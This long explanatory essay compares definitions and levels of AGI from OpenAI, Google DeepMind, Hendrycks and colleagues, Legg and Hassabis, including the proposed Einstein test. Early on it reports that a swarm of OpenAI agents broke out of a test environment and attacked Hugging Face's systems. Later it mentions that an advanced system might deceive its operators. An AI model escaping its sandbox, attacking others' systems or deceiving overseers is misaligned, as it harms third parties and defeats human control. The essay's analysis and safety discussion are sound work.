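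Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 3.1 figure as days of "research output", but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran. An agent may achieve much more or less in an hour than a person. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more cautiously describes the figure as the amount of work OpenAI gives to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but noted that they also had far more computing power.

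The figures on human help are more informative about autonomy. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. That is compatible with OpenAI's definition of an intern, who works under direction. It is weaker evidence for Level 3 as Bloomberg described it, because a user can't leave an agent alone for several days if it often needs help with a day's work.

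Acting independently for long periods is not enough for Level 3 either, because the agent must also act for its user. Kahn reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. These agents were autonomous, but they were not acting for a user. In 2024 Axios had pointed out that OpenAI did not mention AI that acts without human direction in any of its levels.

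The 2028 target is closer to Level 4. Kahn describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. In September OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards this goal.

Safety problems could still delay it. OpenAI wrote in the same post that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, Kahn reports.

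### Inventions and organisations

The case that AI has reached Level 4 is stronger than it was when OpenAI drew up the scale. In 2026 AI models found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. Brockman also told Kantrowitz that a physicist gave an OpenAI model a problem he had been working on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later. If a new proof counts as an invention, these models did more than "aid in invention".

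They did it in fields where answers are relatively easy to check. Brockman said that OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks it could measure, beginning with mathematics and programming, but that teaching a model to write a good poem was harder because poems are harder to grade. Many inventions are also hard to evaluate. To find out whether a new kind of wheelchair is any good, someone has to build it and people have to use it for months. A strict reader could therefore accept that AI has reached Level 4 in mathematics but not in general.

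The evidence for Level 5 is much weaker. In April Brockman described AI "running a business for you" as a future use, and in his example the AI still asks the owner to talk to an upset customer who wants a human. People also still run OpenAI's own research department, although its agents operate for three times as many hours as people work. According to OpenAI, people there set the priorities, choose which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system, and high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

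OpenAI may not want to remove people from these decisions even if it can. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* takes its title from a note by Altman and Pachocki on the company's goals. Level 5 requires only that AI be able to do the work of a whole organisation, so AI might reach it even if people choose to keep the final say and no organisation lets AI do all that work.

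## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's levels of AGI eight months before OpenAI showed employees its five-level scale. Unlike most of OpenAI's levels, Google DeepMind's specify how well a system must perform compared with people.

The researchers started from nine existing ideas of AGI, including Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. They rejected that test because modern chatbots pass some versions of it and it often shows only how easy people are to fool. They also considered a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, to test whether an AI system given $100,000 could make $1 million within months. They liked the emphasis on a long, realistic task, but worried that a system whose only goal is profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

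Morris and colleagues approved of the focus on results and the economic measure in OpenAI's charter, but noted that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. They also objected that a system creates economic value only once someone uses it. That objection applies more to a measure such as revenue than to the charter's wording. They also doubted that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021.

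### Six principles

From these nine cases, the researchers drew six principles for a good definition of AGI:

1. It should concern what a system can do, not how the system does it. Researchers can measure results, but they have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine.
2. It should cover both generality and performance. In reply to Agüera y Arcas's view that chatbots were already AGI, Morris and colleagues argued that a chatbot that often gets its sums or its code wrong doesn't yet perform well enough.
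3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognition means monitoring and directing one's own thinking, and the researchers include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system needs these abilities because its developers can't prepare it for every possible use. Most earlier definitions left out physical tasks, at which AI lagged.
4. It should concern potential, not deployment. Otherwise a law or a safety concern could stop a fully capable system from counting as AGI.
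5. It should rely on tasks that people value in real life, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons. Tests that a computer can mark easily may miss the skills people care about.
6. It should describe a path, not a single endpoint. Levels of driving automation have helped policymakers discuss self-driving cars, and levels of AGI could likewise connect each stage with its own tests and risks.

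### The grid

The levels form a grid with two columns. The narrow column is for systems that do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows rank performance. For example, a system at the 90th percentile does a task better than 90 of every 100 people in the comparison group. The examples in the table are from 2023.

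| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Does not apply | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that followed simple typed instructions | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
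| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None; such a system would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

An evaluator rates a general system at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. For example, a chatbot tested on ten tasks might be Expert at two, Competent at three and Emerging at five. It is Competent or better at only half of the tasks, so it counts as Emerging AGI. If its developer improves it to Competent on one of the five weak tasks, it becomes a Competent AGI, though it still does the other four little better than an unskilled person.

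In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but still Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that depended on getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging AGI. They also recommended that developers publish each model's full mix of levels so that users would know where it was weak.

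A system may do worse in everyday use than in a test. The researchers rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures. Some people made money by selling good prompts.

Several rival definitions of AGI match levels on the grid. Agüera y Arcas's view corresponds to Emerging AGI. Competent AGI is closest to many other definitions, including an early one of Legg's. The researchers thought that reaching this level might bring rapid social change. They placed OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Exceptional AGI, with little explanation. A system that beat the median professional at most work would arguably meet the charter's requirement to outperform humans, but the higher placement makes sense if AI has to outperform nearly anyone an employer could hire.

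### Skilled adults or everyone

For Levels 2 to 4, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, the group includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction matters a great deal for specialised skills.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 20 translate Japanese professionally, 80 are studying it and 900 know none. An AI system translates Japanese better than ten of the professionals and all 980 adults who are not professional translators.

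| Comparison group | People in the group | People the AI outperforms | Percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 20 | 10 | 50th | Competent |
| Everyone who knows some Japanese | 100 | 90 | 90th | Expert |
| All adults | 1,000 | 990 | 99th | Exceptional |

The AI's translations are the same in all three rows. Morris and colleagues rule out the last comparison, but they don't specify how much skill a "skilled adult" needs, so an evaluator could defend either of the first two. Their rating of DALL-E 2 is not entirely consistent with their own rule. They called it Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but the rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw well.

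The choice of comparison group matters much less for tasks that almost every adult can do, such as following a simple story. But many cognitive tasks are specialised, so even a Competent AGI would need the skills of many professions.

### Which tasks, and how many

Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks make a system general, what share of them it must master, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. They thought no list of tasks could ever be complete, so they proposed a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. It would include open-ended tasks that need human judges.

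"Levels of AGI" makes remarks about the share of tasks a system must be able to do that are hard to reconcile. It defines the levels by performance on "most" tasks, but later says the required share will probably be very high, though below 100%. It also says critics can show that a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would qualify under the definition, but not under either of the later remarks.

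A rule based on "most" tasks also doesn't show which ones a system fails. Suppose two systems each pass 90 of 100 tasks, but one fails ten unrelated puzzles and the other fails every task that involves learning something new. Both could receive the same level, although an employer could train only the first for a new job.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang drew a more radical conclusion from AI's uneven abilities. They noted that AI models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Because such abilities don't arrive together, they argued, there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, and policymakers should instead watch for specific dangerous abilities, such as expert-level virology. This is sensible advice for a government that wants to prevent a particular disaster, but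 it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how broad AI's abilities have become.

The grid also treats breadth crudely, with only two columns. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this choice in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality. More columns might help to classify a system that could do every task in a law firm but nothing else, which would be too broad for the narrow column and too specialised for the general one.

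In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Legg, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and other researchers avoid choosing tasks by describing progress in terms of a system's expected performance across all computable tasks. Legg and Hutter had devised this measure earlier. Nobody can run a test with infinitely many tasks, so the score is hypothetical. The researchers note that two systems with similar scores may be good at very different things, so the measure would not solve the problem of uneven ability either.

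### Levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues kept autonomy separate from the grid. They described six ways for people and AI to divide work and estimated how capable AI would have to be for each one to be likely to succeed.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | AI likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
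| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does some of the work | Making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works with full autonomy | Running errands as a personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

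Better AI makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. For example, the researchers wrote that even when fully self-driving cars are common, learners may need to practise in an ordinary car and enthusiasts may prefer one. Similarly, a hospital might own an AI system that diagnoses illness better than its doctors, but use it only to check their conclusions. The system's rating on Google DeepMind's grid would still reflect its full ability. Under OpenAI's charter, its status as AGI would depend on whether "highly autonomous" describes what a system can do or how people use it.

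The risks also change with autonomy. People who rely on AI as a tool may lose their own skills, while an autonomous agent might pursue the wrong goals or help a few people concentrate power.

Morris and colleagues assumed that a fully autonomous (Level 5) agent would act as people intend without constant oversight and would consult them when appropriate.

### Planning for the 99th percentile

In April 2025 Google DeepMind released a long paper on how to make AGI safe. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described the levels of AGI as a way to classify and compare AI systems, assess their risks and track progress. The safety researchers chose to prepare for Exceptional AGI, which matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and left the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

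The 2023 paper gives a reason to aim that high. Morris and colleagues expected Expert AGI to displace many workers, but thought the most extreme risks would probably emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. For example, a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them to achieve a goal they had specified badly. Safety measures that worked only for Competent AGI could fail against such a system.

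Google's blog post about the safety paper used a lower threshold, defining AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and saying that it could arrive within the coming years (Google, 2025). That definition is closer to Competent AGI, two levels below the systems considered in the safety paper. A company can reasonably prepare for systems more capable than its definition of AGI requires, but forecasts for the two levels are not interchangeable.

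### Ten faculties

In March 2026, a team that again included Morris and Legg proposed how to build a test for the grid, which still lacked one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues used research in psychology and neuroscience to divide human cognition into ten faculties and considered how well existing benchmarks covered them.

| Faculty | What it involves | Existing tests, March 2026 |
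|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and interpreting sights, sounds and text | Useful ones exist |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Not singled out |
| Attention | Concentrating on what matters | Large gaps |
| Learning | Gaining new knowledge and skills | Large gaps |
| Memory | Storing and recalling information | Useful ones exist for world knowledge |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Not singled out |
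| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Large gaps |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas | Not singled out |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | Useful ones exist |
| Social cognition | Understanding other people and responding suitably | Large gaps |

Problem solving and social cognition each combine several of the other eight abilities. Morris and colleagues had treated learning and metacognition as essential to generality in the 2023 framework, but more than two years later researchers still had no good way to test either thoroughly. When Google DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it also launched a competition on the data-science website Kaggle to develop new tests.

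Burnell and colleagues proposed comparing AI with people in three stages. The AI system first attempts many tasks that target each of the ten faculties. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty. These ten percentages form the system's cognitive profile.

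The human sample would represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, a very different group from the "skilled adults" of 2023. Few people in such a sample would know any Japanese, so an AI that translated Japanese as well as a median professional might reach the 99th percentile. The difference matters less for tests of attention or reasoning, which don't depend on specialist training.

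The profiles deal with uneven ability better than the grid does. A system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, however good it is at the other nine. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions. They did not call any of these profiles AGI.

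Averages within a faculty can still hide a weakness. Memory, for example, includes knowing facts, recalling events and remembering to do something later. A system that had encyclopaedic knowledge but forgot every appointment might get a middling score for memory if the researchers averaged its results.

Another problem with public benchmarks is that their questions and answers can end up in the data that companies use to train AI. A model may then do well because it has already seen the answers. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommended private tests, with independent auditors to check both the tasks and the results. The auditors are important because outside researchers can't freely inspect the questions in private tests.

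Deciding what counts as part of the AI is also hard. Burnell and colleagues preferred to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledged that this is like concluding that a calculator makes someone more intelligent. If an AI looks up the answers in a history test, its score reflects how well it searches the internet, not how much it remembers. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory alone.

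### A single score for AGI

Seven months after arguing that AGI had no clear finish line, Hendrycks and Schmidt co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which defines it as a score of 100% on tests of ten cognitive areas, each worth ten points. The paper takes most of its structure from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human ability tests.

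| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The ten-point limit means a system can't make up for a poor memory with superhuman mathematics. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so further progress there would not have raised its total. But the total depends on how the researchers weight the areas. If long-term memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine areas shared the remaining 80 equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%.

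Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that the total score could be misleading. A system could score 90% and still be unable to store new long-term memories, which they compared to amnesia. They recommended that evaluators publish the score for each area, much as Burnell and colleagues later proposed with their profiles.

They were more suspicious of tools than Burnell and colleagues. In their view, developers often use one of a model's strengths to hide a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories may reread large amounts of text each time it answers, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search for them. These workarounds can make a system more useful, but rereading takes a lot of computing power and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who wants to hire an AI may care only about the result, but predicting where it will fail requires knowing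 how it got there.

Hendrycks and colleagues specified types of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can switch to better tests as they appear. Evaluators can reword the questions or use similar new ones to detect models trained on the answers. However, people grade the results themselves and may score the same model differently.

The "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is one highly proficient person, not a combination of every profession. A system could therefore score 100% while knowing less law than a median lawyer, whereas a Competent AGI might need to know as much. Their standard is stricter in another respect, because it requires mastery of all ten areas, while a Competent AGI may be weak at a minority of tasks. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply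 than people. OpenAI's charter definition of AGI is closer to replacement AI than to their definition of AGI.

### Minimal and full AGI

Legg uses a simpler scale than the grid when he makes forecasts. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarises an interview in which he placed full AGI and ASI above minimal AGI. Minimal AGI need only do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony.

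Morris and colleagues placed Legg's earlier definition at Competent AGI, but his minimal AGI seems easier to reach. Most people can't translate Japanese, so a minimal AGI wouldn't have to either. A Competent AGI would have to translate it as well as a median translator, unless translation were one of the minority of tasks it could do poorly.

Legg's colleagues have also used "AGI" for something close to the lower end of his scale. According to AI寒武纪 in *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告* ("A major report from Google DeepMind"), the 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* describes AGI as roughly as intelligent as one person, with median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The 2023 grid required ASI to outperform every individual human, but the 2026 report requires it to outperform, in almost every field, tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years.

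In September 2026 Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026) ("DeepMind co-founder warns"), which reports on his interview with the *Financial Times*. He had told The Decoder's interviewer, Hannah Fry, that full AGI would follow three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028.

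According to 凤凰网, Legg told the *Financial Times* that the latest models could do impressive things, but he doubted that GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI. His disagreement with Brockman about "the AGI era" is therefore about what the models can do, and not only about the word. The Chinese report paraphrases OpenAI's definition as most economically valuable *cognitive* work. OpenAI's charter does not limit the definition to cognitive work, so Legg was doubting that Astra met a version that is easier for software to satisfy.

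What Hassabis means by "AGI" is much more like full AGI than minimal AGI. Legg could therefore announce the arrival of minimal AGI years before Hassabis would say that AGI had arrived, even if the two agreed about everything AI systems could do.

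## Hassabis's standard: all human cognitive capabilities

In the interview *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, held at Davos in January 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Demis Hassabis about Altman's suggestion that AGI had already been reached. Hassabis rejected it and said that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". He said that an AGI system must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He included the rarest achievements, such as creating a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a new genre of art, as Picasso and Mozart did.

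In September, Hassabis, Legg and Manyika used much the same definition in the DeepMind Institute's launch essay. Constantin summarises their definition of AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

Hassabis also told Kantrowitz that there has always been a scientific definition of AGI, but there have been several, including Gubrud's in 1997 and the less demanding one that Legg uses. Hassabis's standard does have one scientific advantage over OpenAI's charter, which depends on jobs and prices that change over time. His reference point is what human beings have already thought of, such as general relativity, so it stays fixed.

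It is less clear whether the standard includes physical abilities. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he would add "physical intelligence" and mentioned elite athletes. Morris and colleagues had deliberately left physical tasks out of Google DeepMind's levels, and the word "cognitive" in Hassabis's shorter definition seems to exclude them too. Physical intelligence could still count as cognitive, since a tennis player's brain plans and corrects every serve. An AI system might then need to control a robot well without having a body of its own.

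### The argument from the brain

Hassabis explained his reasons in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*. He calls the human brain the "only existence proof" that general intelligence is possible, so he uses it as the reference point for what general intelligence includes. Brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people used them to invent the scientific method, telescopes and computers, and to create great works of art and philosophy. He concludes that we won't know for sure that a system is fully general until it can match that entire range.

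The first premise is hard to dispute, but the next step is weaker. An existence proof shows that something is possible, and there may be other ways to do it. Birds showed that heavy objects could fly, but aeroplanes fly without having all of a bird's abilities. The conclusion is also about how we could be certain that a system is general. Matching the whole human range would settle the matter, but a system might be general and still lack some human ability. Some people can't recognise faces, for example, and they are still considered generally intelligent.

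Hassabis accepts that the brain isn't perfectly general. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which, roughly, no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. Every finite system has to specialise to some degree. He is impressed that the brain can learn almost anything, and he told Kantrowitz that by "general" he means "general learning".

That suggests a somewhat different standard. A system that knew no Japanese would meet it if it could learn the language as well as a person. Speaking every language would not be enough if the system could learn nothing new. This standard also makes "all" easier to test, because an evaluator would not have to check every skill that any human has ever had. Yet most of Hassabis's examples are finished achievements, and he has not said how quickly an AGI would have to learn or from how much experience.

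### What Hassabis thinks is missing

Continual learning is the most obvious gap. A model learns during training, but using it afterwards does not change it, so information it looks up in one session is missing from the next unless other software has saved it. DeepMind's game-playing programs could build on what they had already learned. Hassabis told Kantrowitz it remained to be seen whether such methods would work in the real world, which is much messier than a game.

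Better memory is a related need. Developers have made models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) much longer, but Hassabis would rather have a system that stores only what is important, as brains do. 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) ("Make AI like Einstein?") reports his view, as of June, that long contexts won't produce long-term intelligence and that agents must also consolidate memories without forgetting.

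Hassabis also wants AI systems to plan over years. A student may spend four years on a degree to get a better job ten years later, but Hassabis thought that AI could plan only over much shorter periods. Part of his solution is a "world model", an internal representation of how objects behave and what causes what, which would let a system predict the results of an action before taking it.

Consistency matters to Hassabis because current systems fail in unexpected ways. In *Dædalus* he said that a model could solve very hard problems from the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and then get elementary mathematics wrong when someone worded the question slightly differently, which a human mathematician would not do. He added that an average person could easily find things that language models couldn't do, such as learning a new game.

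The last gap is coming up with original ideas. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science, and he thought no AI system could yet do it as well as the best scientists. This emphasis fits what he wants AGI for. By his account in McDowell (2026), he told investors in 2010 that he planned to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else".

In January Hassabis leaned towards thinking that AGI would need one or two more big breakthroughs as well as larger models. By September he and his fellow directors expected the remaining gaps to close soon.

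### All and most

The table uses an invented AI system to show how much the word "all" matters in Hassabis's standard. It scores the system on the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues proposed. Each score is the percentage of skilled adults that the system outperforms. For simplicity, each faculty counts as one task.

| Faculty | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 72 | 72 |
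| Generation | 95 | 95 |
| Attention | 61 | 61 |
| Learning | 8 | 55 |
| Memory | 34 | 60 |
| Reasoning | 93 | 93 |
| Metacognition | 22 | 52 |
| Executive functions | 55 | 55 |
| Problem solving | 96 | 96 |
| Social cognition | 68 | 68 |

The first version reaches the 50th percentile in seven faculties and the 90th in three. Google DeepMind's grid is based on performance across most tasks, so this system counts as a Competent AGI. It clearly fails Hassabis's standard, because it is worse at learning than 92% of people, has a poor memory, and is poor at recognizing its own mistakes.

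Its developer then fixes all three weaknesses. The improved version reaches the 50th percentile in every faculty but still reaches the 90th in only three, so its level on the grid doesn't change. For Hassabis, this could be the developer's most important improvement. Whether the system now meets his standard depends on whose capabilities "all" refers to.

### Typical people or the best

Under one reading, an AGI must do everything that a typical person can do. Legg defines minimal AGI this way, and the improved system might well qualify. It may even exceed this standard, since many ordinary people are below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher.

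Under the other reading, an AGI must be able to do whatever any human has done. Hassabis's references to Einstein, Mozart and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan suggest this reading. The improved system would fail, and percentiles would do little to show when a better one had passed, because the top 1% of the world's adults is more than 50 million people, very few of whom have changed physics.

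Kantrowitz objected that a system with all these abilities would be a superintelligence. Hassabis replied that it would not, because individual humans have come up with new theories. He reserves "superintelligence" for abilities no human has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites.

His reply holds for each ability separately, but no individual has ever had them all. A system that equalled the greatest person in every field would be far more capable than any human who has lived, even if it did not surpass any of those people in their own fields. It would fall just short of superintelligence on the levels grid, which requires a system to outperform all humans. On the second reading, then, Hassabis's AGI is very nearly what Google DeepMind's researchers call ASI.

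The launch essay can be read either way, which may be why Legg and Hassabis could both sign it. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, quotes the three directors' warning that researchers writing for the institute "will not always agree".

Eight days after the launch, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive through societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model. Human achievements also come from many people with different skills, so a society of agents, with one good at physics and another at music, may be the fairer comparison. Hassabis's definition requires "a system", so he would have to decide whether such a society counts as one.

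### The Einstein test

According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* ("Hassabis changes his tune on AGI"), Hassabis regards high scores on fixed benchmarks as improvements at narrow tasks. He has proposed an "Einstein test" to check for the highest kind of creativity. Researchers would train an AI system only on what people knew before a certain date, then see whether it could make a discovery that Einstein made a few years later.

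Reports disagree about the details.

| Account | Last year of knowledge | Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis in *Dædalus* | 1910 | General relativity (1915) |
| Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'* | 1911 | General relativity (1915) |
| 程 | Before 1901 | Einstein's papers of 1905, including special relativity |
| 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) | 1901 | Special relativity (1905) |

The *Dædalus* version is in Hassabis's own words. 程 dates the proposal of the test to February 2026. The versions may differ only because Hassabis chooses different dates when he speaks, since he offered the 1910 version as an example.

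The cutoff date changes how much help the system gets. By 1910 Einstein had published special relativity, which deals with space, time and motion but leaves out gravity. He had also realized that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, the idea that led him to general relativity. An AI with a 1910 cutoff could read about both. In 1911 he calculated how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight and got about half the correct figure, so a 1911 cutoff could give the AI another large hint.

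With a 1901 cutoff, the system would have none of Einstein's work on relativity, but it would also lack some of the evidence he used. His 1905 explanation of how light knocks electrons out of metal drew on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902, so a system that failed to find this explanation might have lacked the data rather than the creativity.

### Could anyone run it?

The first difficulty is finding clean training data. Researchers would have to train a new model on old texts, because relativity has influenced too much of a modern model's training data for an instruction to ignore everything after 1910 to work. They would also have to check the old texts for later editions, modern introductions and misdated scans. Even then, the new model would have far less training data than a modern one, and might fail for that reason. Researchers could use a modern AI to generate more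 text in the style of 1910, but that AI was trained on material about relativity and might include some of it.

The question can also give away the answer, as "Could gravity be the curvature of space and time?" obviously does. "What is wrong with Newton's account of gravity?" is better, but it still narrows the search, and Hassabis thinks choosing the question is the hardest part. So a fair instruction might be as vague as "improve physics".

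Someone then has to recognise a success. If the system produced 10,000 theories and one was general relativity, a modern physicist could pick it out at once, but only because she already knows it is right. To match Einstein, the system would have to choose that theory itself, explain why it was better than the others and derive predictions that astronomers could check.

Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. If a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding general relativity on each attempt, 5,000 attempts would give it a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. Allowing that many attempts may be fair, since thousands of physicists were also at work in 1910. But a laboratory that announced the success without disclosing the number of attempts would make the system look much more reliable than it was.

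In *Dædalus*, Hassabis and Manyika discuss whether a single spark of brilliance or a set of tests should decide if a system is AGI, and Hassabis asks for both. Before a system is even a candidate, he wants several clear examples of invention, such as new physics, a conjecture that mathematicians find very meaningful, or a game as elegant as Go. He then wants an exhaustive search for flaws, and a system that discovered relativity but could not learn a simple card game would fail.

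New discoveries would be better evidence than old ones, because no training text could contain the answer. But they take time to judge. Astronomers did not observe starlight bending as general relativity predicts until 1919, and mathematicians may need decades to find out whether a conjecture leads to further results.

In a commentary, 虎嗅网 argues that AI would fail the 1901 version of the test however much computing power it had. The argument relies on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, the set of concepts and rules that scientists of a period share. In the late nineteenth century, Newton's mechanics implied that an observer moving towards a beam of light should measure a higher speed, while James Clerk Maxwell's equations gave light a fixed speed. Einstein resolved the conflict by giving up absolute time, which most physicists had tried to keep. According to 虎嗅网, a language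 model could find the contradiction and propose many solutions, but it would evaluate them by the old rules, because it learned what is reasonable from old texts.

This argument would also rule out Einstein, who learned physics from old texts and still questioned them. If the difference is that he could reason about which assumption to drop, the commentary needs evidence that AI can't do this, and it includes no experiment. Its point about choosing between theories is stronger. A model can list strange hypotheses very easily, but it is hard to know which one deserves ten years of work.

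### People who would fail

Almost everyone would fail the Einstein test. Thousands of physicists had access to the same journals in 1910, and hardly any came close to developing general relativity. Even Einstein needed help with the geometry from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. Yet the other physicists clearly had general intelligence.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that such discoveries are rare but possible "with the human brain architecture". His standard is what that kind of brain can do, whether or not a particular person ever makes such a discovery.

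Hassabis's standard is inconsistent because it compares a whole kind of brain with a single AI system. If one model passed the test, the same reasoning would count another model with the same architecture but different training as AGI, even if it had never produced an original idea. Few people would accept that without seeing what the second model could do. It would be more consistent to judge each AI system by what it can do, as employers judge people, but most people would then fail the test.

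The test is therefore informative only if a system passes it fairly, which would show an ability that very few humans have. A system that failed might still have all the abilities of an ordinary person, including learning a trade or raising a child.

### Solving and posing

In *Dædalus*, Hassabis used the Riemann hypothesis to explain what AI lacked. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed this conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Hassabis thought that coming up with such a conjecture was much harder than solving a difficult problem. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI.

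By Hassabis's reasoning, the proof does not meet his standard because Riemann had already chosen the question and generations of mathematicians had confirmed that it was worth answering. Hassabis made the same point to Kantrowitz in January, when he called AI's solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős good but far from true invention.

His account of which problems suit AI helps explain the difference. He looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Searching for a proof has a clear objective because a computer can check each step. Finding an important new idea doesn't, since a program could generate a million true statements about prime numbers and nearly all of them would be uninteresting.

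But the distinction is less sharp than he makes it sound. Mathematicians often have to invent new concepts to prove an old conjecture, and those concepts can matter more than the result. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by proving much of another conjecture that connected two distant fields. Einstein was partly solving a problem that physicists already had. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light, so one theory had to change.

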